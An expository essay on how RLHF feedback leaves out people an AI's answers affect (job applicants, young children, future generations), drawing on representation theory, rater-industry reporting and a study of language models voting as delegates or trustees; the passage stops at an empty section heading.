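# Trustees and Advocates for People Affected by AI but Absent from Its Feedback

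## How human feedback trains an AI system, and who is left out

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that a company first trains to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. At that stage the program will continue abusive text as readily as helpful text. To turn it into an assistant, the company has people called raters judge its answers, usually by picking the better of two, and then trains it further to make answers like the ones they picked more likely. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The raters are a small group compared with the people the answers affect, many of whom have never used the program.

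Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, imagine a "stakeholder population" of everyone an AI system will affect, all of whose preferences would ideally count. In a footnote they add that some stakeholders, such as small children and animals, might need "dedicated others" to represent them. The idea of trustees and advocates for absent parties is meant to explain who these others would be, what they would do while a system is in training, and why anyone should trust them. An absent party is any person, group or other being who is affected by an AI system's answers but has no part in its feedback. A representative is anyone who rates, argues or decides on that party's behalf. Representatives act as trustees when they use their own judgment of what is good for the party, and as advocates when they put the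 party's case to others who decide.

### Four steps from a comparison to a trained system

An employer might paste a job applicant's CV into an assistant and ask for a summary. During training, a rater compares two answers to a request like this. Answer A is crisp and flags a two-year gap in employment as a concern. Answer B mentions the gap without comment. The rater, thinking of what an employer would find useful, picks A. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps, and the rater's choice is part of the first.

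In the second step, the developer combines the picks of several raters, for instance by majority vote. If the developer instead pools every pick without a stated rule, the next step combines them implicitly, and the result reproduces the raters' vote shares. Conitzer and colleagues regard this as an opaque or flawed way to aggregate preferences.

The third step fits a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score. The link between scores and picks is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference:

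$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The chance depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, about 73 per cent with a lead of one point, and about 88 per cent with a lead of two.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, write the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as a single sum over all compared pairs. Sorting the same sum by person gives

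$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{i}\;\sum_{(a,b)\in D_i}\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

where $D_i$ is the set of comparisons that person $i$ supplied, and $a$ is the answer that $i$ chose over $b$. Every comparison adds a penalty. If the reward model gave the chosen answer a 90 per cent chance, the penalty is about 0.11; if it gave that answer only 10 per cent, the penalty is 2.3. The fitting therefore works hardest on the picks that the current scores get wrong.

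Now let $i$ be the job applicant. She supplied no comparisons, so $D_i$ is empty and her part of the sum is zero whatever the scores are. It therefore adds no penalty to a reward model that favours unfair summaries of her, or to one that favours fair summaries. The fitted scores would be the same if her preferences were reversed.

The fourth step trains the assistant itself to write answers that score well. Sahoo and colleagues give the objective as

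$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

in which $\pi_\theta$ is the assistant in training, $y$ an answer it produces, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood before this step. The first part rewards high scores. The second charges for drifting away from the earlier model, at a price that $\beta$ sets. The applicant does not appear in this line either, except in so far as the original text collection happened to contain decent attitudes toward people like her.

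The applicant's interests can still influence training. If a rater thinks "that's unfair to the applicant" and picks answer B, that choice works in her favour. But it reflects the rater's picture of her, formed with whatever attention the rater had to spare, and this feedback helps her only if strangers think of her.

Some developers use variants of this method. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, so people who supplied no comparisons are still left out. In constitutional AI, a language model ranks responses according to written principles. The applicant's position then depends on who wrote the principles, and Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide who gets a say in them.

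Feedback that does enter training may not reflect the rater's real view. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot. They looked for this in PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, by comparing the scores people gave to closely similar prompts. In about a fifth of those pairs, the scores differed by 15 points or more. Raters who must choose between two pieces of advice about a stranger's life seem likely to make up preferences in this way, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on raters to stand in for other people.

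### Three absent parties

The applicant is the easiest of three cases that show different kinds of absence. She is an adult with views about how an employer should hear of her employment gap, and a developer could have asked her, or people like her, but nobody did. If she uses the same assistant at home, she may well send feedback on its answers to her own requests, but she will never see the summary that lost her an interview.

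The second case is a four-year-old whose separating parents ask an assistant how to divide the child's week between them. The child exists and will live with the arrangement for years. A patient adult could talk to the child and learn about a favourite bedroom or a fear of long car journeys. But the child cannot weigh two custody plans against each other, so better recruitment would not make it possible to use four-year-olds as raters.

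In the third case, a city engineer asks for advice on a sea wall. The cheaper design would save the present council money but is likely to fail in the next century. Most of the people affected by the flooding would be born after 2100, so nobody can consult them. Who will exist then also depends partly on choices people make now.

The applicant can be included by recruiting applicants to give feedback. The child and people born after 2100 can be represented only by other people acting on their behalf, or by rules that somebody else writes.

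### What raters are for

Coyne argues that how bad it is to be missing from the raters depends on what the raters are there to do, and distinguishes three roles that developers tend to treat as one.

In the first role, extension, raters apply the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. OpenAI's researchers wrote openly that they were aligning InstructGPT, a 2022 system, to their own preferences. They screened raters for agreement with their own judgments, with 75 per cent as a soft cut-off. On this view, Coyne says, worries about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced. The applicant is no more missing from the rater pool than she would be from a company's style guide. If the developer wants fair summaries, it should write that into the instructions and reject raters who ignore them. This offers absent parties some comfort, because responsibility clearly stays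 with the developer.

Raters may instead supply evidence. If it is evidence of what the community thinks, the pool works like an opinion poll and a missing group is a sampling error. If it is evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer does harm, Coyne appeals to standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given position often see harms that outsiders overlook. A pool without job seekers then lacks information, and it needs a wide range of raters even if their numbers do not match the population's. This view leaves some room for substitutes. Nobody can ask a four-year-old about custody plans, but child psychologists and adults whose parents separated when they were small know something about the subject, and a hydrologist can testify about the sea wall.

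On the third view, raters have authority, so their choices bind the developer because of who they are, whether or not they are right. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature" and sets two conditions: its members must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer must consent to be bound. Absence is most serious on this view, because even a pool that got every custody question right would lack standing to decide for people whom its selection had shut out. A fair lottery would include some job seekers, but no lottery among living people can include someone born after 2100. A pool that claims authority over the sea wall therefore needs a further argument for letting anyone speak for people not yet born.

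Coyne thinks evidence and authority can combine, as in a jury's verdict, which counts both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how courts select them. But extension and authority cannot combine. A developer that screens its raters for agreement and then presents them as the voice of the public keeps control while appearing to hand over responsibility. Coyne tentatively calls this "responsibility laundering". The warning applies even more strongly to representatives of absent parties, because a child or an unborn person will never complain that the representative was controlled by the developer.

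The appropriate role depends on the question. Coyne assigns matters of tone mostly to extension, medication doses to evidence, and whether an assistant should take political stances to authority. Custody advice falls into more than one category. It depends partly on how frequent moves between homes affect small children, which is a factual question, and partly on how much a parent's new job should weigh against the child's routine, which reasonable people dispute.

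### Who gives feedback in 2025 and 2026

Early RLHF projects found raters through crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk and contractors such as Scale AI. Contract work still dominates, and it has grown. In May, The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a September Guardian article that described thousands of workers rating and moderating Google's AI products through the same firm, though the two counts may cover different jobs. One rater described doing dozens of tasks a day with ten minutes for each, which leaves little time to think about people who aren't in the conversation.

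Other firms recruit specialists. Mercor, which has supplied OpenAI and Anthropic, has a network of more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers, its chief executive told Fast Company, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. The same article reports that Surge AI, a rival, counts its gig workers in the hundreds of thousands. Both figures are the companies' own. Mercor says that only about 30,000 people work on its platform in a given week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. An AI interviews applicants by video, and Mercor claims to accept 1 to 2 per cent of them, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. In Coyne's terms this is recruitment for evidence, which selects for expertise, so the resulting pool cannot be assumed to resemble the public.

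Feedback work is changing too. The 凤凰网 feature follows a laid-off writer who joined several hundred others in drafting questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for marking a chatbot's replies. Each task took hours, and managers referred to the company behind the project only as "the client". Criteria, like comparisons, can leave out harm to third parties, and an answer loses no marks for a harm that no criterion mentions.

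The makeup of the whole rater pool is hard to establish. Chalkidis's *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed the public documents of six model families from five companies and found that they mostly explain the format of the rating task and disclose little about how the companies select and train raters, or about the raters' backgrounds. Sahoo and colleagues put the typical pool at about a thousand people, mostly from Western, educated and rich populations. That number looks out of date beside Mercor's 30,000 a week, though many of those people do work other than comparing answers. The claim that raters come from a narrow range of backgrounds is more plausible, but it is hard to check because the companies disclose so little.

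Users also give feedback, and OpenAI gives it weight in its Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. The revision of 29 October 2026 treats a user's comments and context as the evidence of how that user wants answers written, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The new version is founded on faithfulness to what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In the hiring case, the employer is a user but the applicant is not, so her protection has to come from another of the document's five values, minimising harm.

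Public-input exercises reach people who are not contractors and may not be customers. In 2023 OpenAI announced grants for experiments in democratic input, and it chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to its event notice *Collective Alignment*. Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written constitution, from the same period, consulted only people in the United States. OpenAI consulted more widely in August 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, all able to read English. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of a language model applying the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, deferred others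 and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. By Coyne's test, the participants gave evidence but had no authority.

OpenAI acknowledges several limits of the exercise, including that participants judged each answer in isolation. In the company's example, they could approve of erotica without considering children's safety. Nothing in the task prompted them to think of anyone outside the conversation.

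Sometimes participants sided with absent people anyway. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that the same participants had written or rated for 986 prompts, then tested those criteria on 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. The women concerned are absent, like the applicant with the gap in her CV, but the participants took their side. The published criteria include warning the manager about the law, avoiding sexist stereotypes and stating a clear moral objection.

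The researchers then condensed each list to at most four highly rated criteria that did not conflict. In the hiring example, the moral objection dropped out; some participants had wanted a neutral, non-judgmental tone. Of the four remaining criteria, two protect the women directly, by challenging the stereotype and ruling out men-only advertising. The other two appeal to the manager's own interests, by citing legal risk and the business advantages of women in leadership. Raters can speak up for people who are absent, but a summary of what they said can shift the emphasis back toward the person asking. Raters may also find it easier to speak up for job candidates than for the other absent parties. Most raters have applied for a job and remember what it was like, but they will remember less about being four years old and have no experience of life in the next century.

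## What it means to represent someone who did not choose you

The participants who objected to the manager's hiring plan took the women's side, though nobody had asked them to and the women never heard about it. Whether they represented the women depends on what "represent" means. Political theorists define it in several ways, but most of them had elections in mind, and the job applicant, the four-year-old and the people born after 2100 did not elect anyone to speak for them.

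### Pitkin's five senses of representation

The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin's plainest definition of "represent" is to "make present again", but people use the word in different senses, which Pitkin distinguished and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. Authorisation is the process by which someone gets the position, such as an election or an appointment. Accountability is the power of the represented to punish the representative, or at least to get a response. Someone may also represent a group by likeness, because they resemble its members or have lived through the same things, or as a symbol, because the members accept them as standing for the group. The last sense is acting for others, which is judged by whether the representative's actions serve those people's interests.

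In all three test cases, the represented party has authorised nobody, but someone else can appoint a representative. Courts appoint guardians ad litem for children, and Coyne points out that an organisation can create a role with authority over itself, as governments do when they set up independent agencies to supervise them. Such an appointment can be valid, but its authority still comes from the court or organisation. In Pitkin's scheme, authorisation determines only whether representatives hold their posts properly and provides no standard for judging how well they do the job.

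A four-year-old also can't hold a representative accountable by voting them out. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability through the threat of punishment from an older meaning of the word, in which representatives explain what they did and why. Mansbridge's example is the written opinions of the US Supreme Court. A representative for the child could likewise write down their reasons for the child to read at eighteen. Mansbridge also thinks it is often more efficient to pick someone who already wants what the represented want than to monitor and punish afterwards. But in Mansbridge's model the represented choose their representative, which absent parties can't do.

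Likeness works best for the applicant, because a developer can find raters with gaps in their own CVs. Pitkin distrusted it and thought people should choose representatives for what they do. Mansbridge finds it useful where people have not yet worked out what their interests are. This fits applicants well, because few of them have considered how an AI system should describe them. But likeness in one respect can hide differences in others. Iris Marion Young, another theorist discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a Latino representative who inadvertently speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. A man whose factory closed and a woman who spent two years nursing her mother both have a CV gap, but they may want an employer to hear different things about it.

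A symbol can represent people only if they accept it, and neither the child nor people born after 2100 can do that. A "seat for the future" might still impress people alive today, which is a reason to be wary of it.

The idea of representation as acting for others still applies in all three cases, but its requirement of responsiveness is hard to meet in one of them. Pitkin's full formula is "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". Pitkin allows that representatives need not follow actual instructions, but the wishes of the represented must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". The child's fear of long car journeys easily meets that condition. People born after 2100 will have wishes about flooding, but no representative working today can learn what they are, so representing these people fits the formula only if we read it generously.

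### Delegates and trustees

Representatives have to decide whether to follow their own judgment or that of the people they represent. Edmund Burke gave his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on 3 November 1774, just after the city had elected him to Parliament. Bristol's other member had told the voters that he ought to treat their instructions as binding, but Burke declined to promise the same. He said he owed the voters close attention and should put their interests before his own, but "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He objected partly on practical grounds, because under binding instructions the decision comes before the discussion, and the people who decide may be three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments.

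Burke meant to act as a trustee, who uses his own judgment. His colleague had offered to be a delegate, who passes on the wishes of the people he represents whether or not he agrees with them. Burke's voters could vote him out, a protection that absent parties lack. He acted against their wishes on several issues, and by 1780 they were so discontented that he could not win, according to an editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke’s Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, an annotated edition of the same speech. He withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham.

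Burke also said that a member of Parliament should pursue the good of the whole nation and refuse to help Bristol at the nation's expense. Andrew Rehfeld (2009) separates this claim from the one about judgment by asking whose good representatives aim at, whose judgment they rely on, and how much the prospect of punishment influences them. The distinction matters for AI feedback because a trustee for the four-year-old would rely on their own judgment, as Burke did, but would aim at the child's good alone. A trustee who also weighed the father's commute and the mother's new job would be doing what an ordinary rater already does, and the child would be no better off.

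The applicant could have a delegate. A developer could show fifty job seekers several summaries of a CV with a gap in it, ask which they would accept, and have the delegate rate summaries accordingly. If most of them want the gap left out, the delegate has to pass that on, even while suspecting that employers will stop trusting summaries that hide things. A trustee with the same suspicion could pick the summary that mentions the gap without comment, reasoning that applicants do better in the long run if employers believe what they read. It is not obvious which of the two represents the applicants better, but the applicants could at least tell the trustee that they disagree.

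A delegate can report that the four-year-old wants to keep a particular bedroom, but no child that age can give instructions about alternating weeks, so a trustee has to supply most of the judgment. People born after 2100 cannot have a delegate, because nobody can find out what they want. If a developer polled living adults on what those people would want from a sea wall, it would learn only what living adults think. A trustee can still reason about future people's interests. They will presumably want houses that don't flood, but it is harder to decide whether to build a stronger wall when the money would otherwise pay for schools or a hospital, which would also benefit them.

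The wording of a rating task can push a representative toward acting as a delegate or as a trustee. "Which answer would this applicant pick?" calls for a delegate's report, or a guess at one, while "Which answer is better for her?" calls for a trustee's judgment. These questions correspond roughly to what lawyers call substituted judgment and best interests, and the same rater could honestly answer them differently.

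### Deciding, arguing and investigating

How much power a representative has is a separate matter from whose judgment they follow. Burke held that members of Parliament were there to deliberate together and then decide, not to form a "congress of ambassadors" in which each maintains one interest as its "agent and advocate" against the others. Suzanne Dovi's 2020 typology, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise distinguishes having a voice from having a vote. Someone can have either without the other. A representative can also have the power to find out what has happened to a person and report it, which involves neither a voice nor a vote.

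In RLHF, these powers act at different points. The applicant's own set of comparisons, $D_i$ in the training loss, is empty. A representative who decides for her fills it with picks, which changes the fitted scores. An advocate leaves it empty and tries to change what other people pick, for instance by giving raters a short note on how an unexplained gap affects a candidate's chances. An investigator might read a thousand summaries after training, find that the assistant treats gaps as warnings, and tell the developer, but the scores change only if the developer acts on the report.

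Someone who is good at one of these jobs may be wrong for another. It is acceptable for an advocate to be one-sided, because somebody else weighs the competing claims. Nadia Urbinati, who thinks all political representation should work like advocacy, wants representatives to have a passionate link to their voters' cause. But if the advocate also rates responses, that one-sidedness directly shapes the reward model. Representatives who rate therefore need to justify how large a share of the ratings they get, since each of their choices counts against somebody else's. Investigators need access to the company's records and enough independence to report unwelcome findings.

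An investigator may help the applicant more than a proxy rater would. The applicant could do the rating herself if a developer asked her, but she will never see the summary that harmed her, and someone with access could. The child seems to need an advocate most. Letting a stranger argue that two plans both ignore the child's routine is a smaller step than letting the stranger choose between them. An investigator can't yet find anyone born after 2100 who has been harmed, but could count how many answers about sea walls mention how long the cheaper design is likely to last.

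### What makes an unelected representative

People often speak for others without being elected or appointed. Theorists disagree about what makes these speakers representatives and when they should have that role.

Under Rehfeld's general theory, from 2006, a person is a representative simply if the relevant audience accepts them as one. Michael Saward examines the claim that the audience is asked to accept. In his scheme, a maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is a description of the referent, the actual person or group. In the custody case, a developer (the maker) presents a child psychologist (the subject) to its raters (the audience) as the voice of the small child who needs stability (the object). The description may not fit the actual four-year-old (the referent), who may care much more about seeing both parents every day. Adults can reject a bad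 description of themselves, but a four-year-old hardly can, and people born after 2100 so far exist only as a description.

Wendy Salkin thinks representatives cannot appoint themselves, although Laura Montanaro writes of self-appointed ones. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), Salkin argues that a person becomes an informal representative only when an audience treats her as one, whether or not she is willing. If a neighbour complains at a council meeting on her own behalf and the councillors treat the complaint as the whole neighbourhood's, she has become its informal representative. In *Democracy within, justice without* (2021), Salkin credits Montanaro, among others, with the point that an informal representative can show scattered people that they share an interest, but holds that nobody can take up the role until an audience confers it.

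Salkin's main example is Booker T. Washington, who in 1895 told an audience of Black and white southerners in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was folly, and pledged the "patient, sympathetic help" of Black Americans to the white South. Black Americans had not elected him. But Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced him as their representative, presidents later asked his advice on race relations, and even W. E. B. Du Bois, a persistent critic, called him the recognised spokesman of ten million people. Du Bois complained that Washington's modest requests gave white Americans an excuse to offer no more. A representative for absent parties could do similar damage. If the child psychologist accepts a mediocre answer about custody, the developer may conclude that children's interests need no further attention.

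If an audience can make someone a representative by treating them as one, developers may already be doing this by accident. Salkin's *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021) allows that people can become representatives against their will or without knowing it. A company that treats its contractors' choices as evidence of what job applicants want has arguably made those contractors the applicants' representatives without telling either group.

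Under these accounts, someone who rates for an absent party would have to meet very different standards. Rehfeld requires only that the relevant audience, whether the developer or someone else, accepts the rater as the party's representative. His theory describes representation well but can't screen out sham representatives. Saward adds tests of legitimacy. The appropriate constituency must accept the claim under reasonable conditions of judgment, and the claimant should appear to owe nothing troubling to anyone "in terms of money or backing", which is a problem for a rater paid by the developer. The applicant's representative could meet both conditions. If the appropriate constituency is people born after 2100, nobody can meet the first condition until those people are alive to judge the claim, which is too late to matter.

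Salkin's requirements are more useful here because some of them apply to the audience. Before treating someone as speaking for a group, an audience must conclude that the person knows enough and is willing, that the group has authorised them or would do so, and that any presumption against the arrangement has been answered. A developer can check knowledge and willingness in an interview, and it can ask some applicants whether they would authorise a given representative. It has to guess whether the child and people born after 2100 would approve, and it has an interest in guessing that they would.

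Once in the role, a representative has two sets of duties, which Salkin calls "democracy within" and "justice without". The first requires them to consult the people they represent, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate dissent. The second requires what they say and do in front of others to work against the injustice the group suffers. When the two conflict, democracy within takes priority unless there is some special justification, because groups with no other voice are at the mercy of whoever speaks for them and cannot remove an unelected representative.

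Salkin worked out these duties for oppressed and marginalised groups, whose members can object even when few people listen. The applicant's representative could carry out both sets of duties. The child's representative can listen to the child, but can't expect the child to offer much criticism of an argument about custody. A representative of people born after 2100 can't consult them, and can be open only to critics who are alive now. So the duties meant to restrain a representative's power are weakest when the people represented depend on the representative most.

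A representative can also displace the people represented, and this danger grows the more able they are to speak for themselves. Salkin quotes the journalist George Monbiot's complaint that because world leaders see the singer Bono as the representative of the poor, they don't invite the poor to speak. A representative can't displace people who don't exist yet. But a developer that hires an employment lawyer to speak for job applicants has a ready excuse for not recruiting any applicants to give feedback, even though applicants are the only one of the three absent parties that could have given it.

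### When language models play delegate and trustee

An experiment with language models shows how much the choice of role can change the answer. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, 39 of them Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on each person's behalf. The proposals covered contested matters, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions.

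As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good each outcome would be for that person, from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. In the simpler version the model gave one short-term and one long-term score for each outcome. Writing $w$ for the weight on the long term, the total for an outcome is

$$U = (1-w)\,u_{\text{short}} + w\,u_{\text{long}}$$

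and the trustee votes for whichever outcome has the higher total. The other version scored six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.

One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. Acting as her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare, citing her politics. Acting as her trustee, it scored a yes vote 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. The researchers, not Maria or Claude, chose the weight $w$ given to the long term. The weighted totals are $55 + 15w$ for yes and $75 - 25w$ for no, so the trustee votes no, as the delegate did, if $w$ is below one half, and yes if it is above.

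The researchers also asked each model for its default answer on every proposal, without giving it a voter to represent. On contested issues, trustees that put heavy weight on the long term moved toward that default. GPT-4o's votes matched its default answers 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee. The figures for Claude Sonnet were 57 and 72 per cent. Across the four models, delegates supported more immigration on behalf of 59 per cent of voters, and trustees on behalf of 92 per cent. Fulay and colleagues consider the delegates' figure a fair reflection of divided American opinion.

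Most of the shift between delegate and trustee votes came from people who disagreed with the models' defaults to begin with. On contested issues, delegate votes for Republicans matched the model's default only 19 per cent of the time, while trustee votes matched it nearly 62 per cent of the time. For Democrats, the match rate fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. It rose from 54 to 76 per cent for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 per cent for those earning over $100,000.

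On the topics where experts agree, trustees generally moved toward the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. The researchers count this in favour of trustees, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models' defaults on these topics almost always matched the experts' position already. A trustee that voted its own opinion would have produced much the same result. GPT-4o mini did not always vote consistently as a trustee. It voted to raise tariffs for 97 per cent of the voters when the proposal was to raise them, and to keep tariffs low for all of them when the proposal was to keep them low.

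The study included no real voters. The trustees departed from a model's prediction of what the public would say, and nobody knows whether their votes would have served anyone's interests. Some of the gap may come from the two roles' different questions, one about a person's likely vote and the other about their welfare. The experiment does show that a representative can change an outcome considerably by judging people's interests instead of reporting their wishes, and that the change can follow the representative's own opinions. It did not include human trustees, who might behave better or worse.

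The researchers could see the trustees drift because they had the delegates' votes for comparison. A developer could run the same check on a trustee for job applicants by asking some applicants. People born after 2100 cannot be asked, so a trustee's own politics could shape every answer about the sea wall without this check revealing it.

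## The case for representing absent parties, premise by premise

Because a representative's bias can go unnoticed, developers need a good reason to appoint one. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. People whose interests a decision affects have a claim to consideration in it.
2. Feedback settles how an AI system treats people outside the rater pool.
3. Those people have no weight in the feedback.
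4. Developers cannot consult some of them, and will not consult others.
5. A representative would serve them better than the alternatives.

The conclusion, that developers should appoint representatives for absent parties, needs all five.

### Why missing preferences matter

One version of the argument is utilitarian. If training should produce the greatest total welfare, a developer that counts only some people's preferences is working from an incomplete sum and may end up with the wrong system. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) includes a formula for the cost. A list of numbers $\psi$ describes a system's effects on the world, and a matching list $\theta_n$ records how much each effect matters to person $n$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives that person's welfare. If $\psi^{*}$ stands for the effects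 with the highest average welfare and $\psi^{\text{RLHF}}$ for the effects of the system that RLHF produces, the average loss is

$$\bar{\theta}^{\top}\big(\psi^{*}-\psi^{\text{RLHF}}\big)\;\geq\;0$$

where $\bar{\theta}$ averages the concerns of everyone, including people who rated nothing.

Suppose a CV summary has two relevant effects, how fast it is to read and how fair it is to the applicant. RLHF produces a system that scores 1 for speed and 0 for fairness, while the best available system scores 0.8 and 1. The employer gives speed a weight of 5 and fairness 0.5, and the applicant gives speed a weight of 0 and fairness 2. The employer's welfare is then 5 under the RLHF system and 4.5 under the best available one, while the applicant's is 0 and 2. Average welfare is therefore 0.75 lower under the RLHF system. But the employer is 0.5 better off because the applicant is absent from the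 feedback, so a scheme that corrects the total will leave some of the system's present users worse off.

The other version starts from fairness or rights, so the applicant can object to an unfair summary even if employers gain more from it than applicants lose. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar case in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study mostly by Google researchers. In their case, an assistant's honest answer to one person would expose another's private life. They doubt that weighing the two interests should settle it, because people usually think of privacy as a right.

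These versions call for different representatives. A utilitarian wants whoever can most accurately estimate how much the absent party stands to gain or lose, which might be a good survey statistician. That representative should have more influence when more people are affected or their stakes are larger, and none if the raters already have the total right. On the fairness version, the applicant needs someone she can complain to, who will press her objection whatever the total is. Her influence also shouldn't depend entirely on numbers. Coyne mentions the view that a minority should have some influence even when it is too small to qualify for ordinary representation.

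In the custody case, a utilitarian representative would report how much the child would lose under a plan, then accept the plan if the parents would gain more. A representative appointed for the sake of fairness would keep objecting to a plan that arranged the child's life around whatever suited the adults.

### Who has a claim to consideration

The first premise is a mild form of what political theorists call the all-affected principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for, that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Fung and Gray, introducing a volume of essays on the principle, point out that many theories of democracy start instead from a fixed group, the citizens of a territory. An AI company has no citizens, and its assistant may affect people in any country,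 so it is hard to see what fixed group the company could start from.

An AI developer could start from its customers, or from whoever happens to be in its rater pool. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) argues against this kind of starting point in *Democratically Binding*. If democracy simply takes existing groups as given, he argues, nobody could have objected on democratic grounds when countries kept women or the working class from voting.

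But Goodin's own view implies that just about everyone in the world should have a vote on just about everything. He restates the principle from his earlier article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), where it covers everyone whom "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" would probably affect. It has to be that broad to avoid circularity, since nobody knows whom a decision will affect until somebody has made it, and the outcome depends on who takes part. A reward model makes this problem worse, if anything, because it scores answers to whatever anyone may type and so really does have an open agenda.

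Goodin thinks including people who turn out to have no stake does no harm, because their random votes will cancel out. This argument doesn't carry over well to feedback, because every rating costs money and raters with no real opinion may still lean the same way, for instance toward the longer answer.

The better reply is that the first premise requires only consideration, not a vote. A developer can consider how summaries affect job seekers without enrolling all of them as raters. Consideration can also come in degrees. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that would make a person's voting weight on each decision proportional to how much it affects her compared with others. Under another rule, from Goodin and Tanasoca, everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. The applicant could then use most of hers on CV summaries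 and none on recipes, though a four-year-old would need someone else to allocate hers.

### People who owe their existence to the decision

People born after 2100 raise a harder problem for the first premise, because the decision may determine which people are born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and its best-known treatment is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes the central passage, in which a community chooses between two economic policies. People would marry different partners and conceive children at different times depending on the policy chosen. Parfit thinks it plausible that, after three centuries, nobody living in the community would have been born if it had chosen the other policy.

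Suppose the city builds the cheaper sea wall and spends the savings on a tram line, and two people meet on a tram. In 2150 their granddaughter's house floods. She can't say that the stronger wall would have made her life better, because if the city had built it, her grandparents wouldn't have met and she would never have been born. If her life is worth living, she has no complaint on her own behalf. Tännsjö concludes that, in the ordinary sense of "affect", large political decisions hardly affect people several generations away, so the all-affected principle doesn't require anyone to include them.

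Tännsjö still believes that careless disposal of nuclear waste is wrong, but he thinks the explanation has to come from a theory such as total utilitarianism, which compares whole outcomes and doesn't need a particular victim. The non-identity problem therefore damages the fairness version of the argument much more than the utilitarian one. A utilitarian can say that a future with fewer flooded houses is better, whoever lives in them, without having to identify anyone to whom the wall was unfair, as someone arguing from fairness must.

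One possible solution is to change what counts as harm. Tännsjö considers the view that we harm people when we cause them to exist below a certain level of welfare. A representative could then insist that whoever lives behind the wall not be flooded out every few years, but would have no grounds to complain about anything above that minimum.

The problem also applies less fully here than in Parfit's case. The first people born after 2100 are about 75 years away, compared with three hundred years in his case, and some will be born elsewhere to parents whom the wall never affected and then move to the city. These people can complain in the ordinary way. Tännsjö also allows that an individual can harm a particular person generations later, for instance by leaving a can of poisoned food where someone will find it. A single answer to a single engineer might do harm in this way. But feedback shapes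 the answers that every engineer gets, so its effects on who is born look more like those of a policy.

### What feedback settles, and whom it ignores

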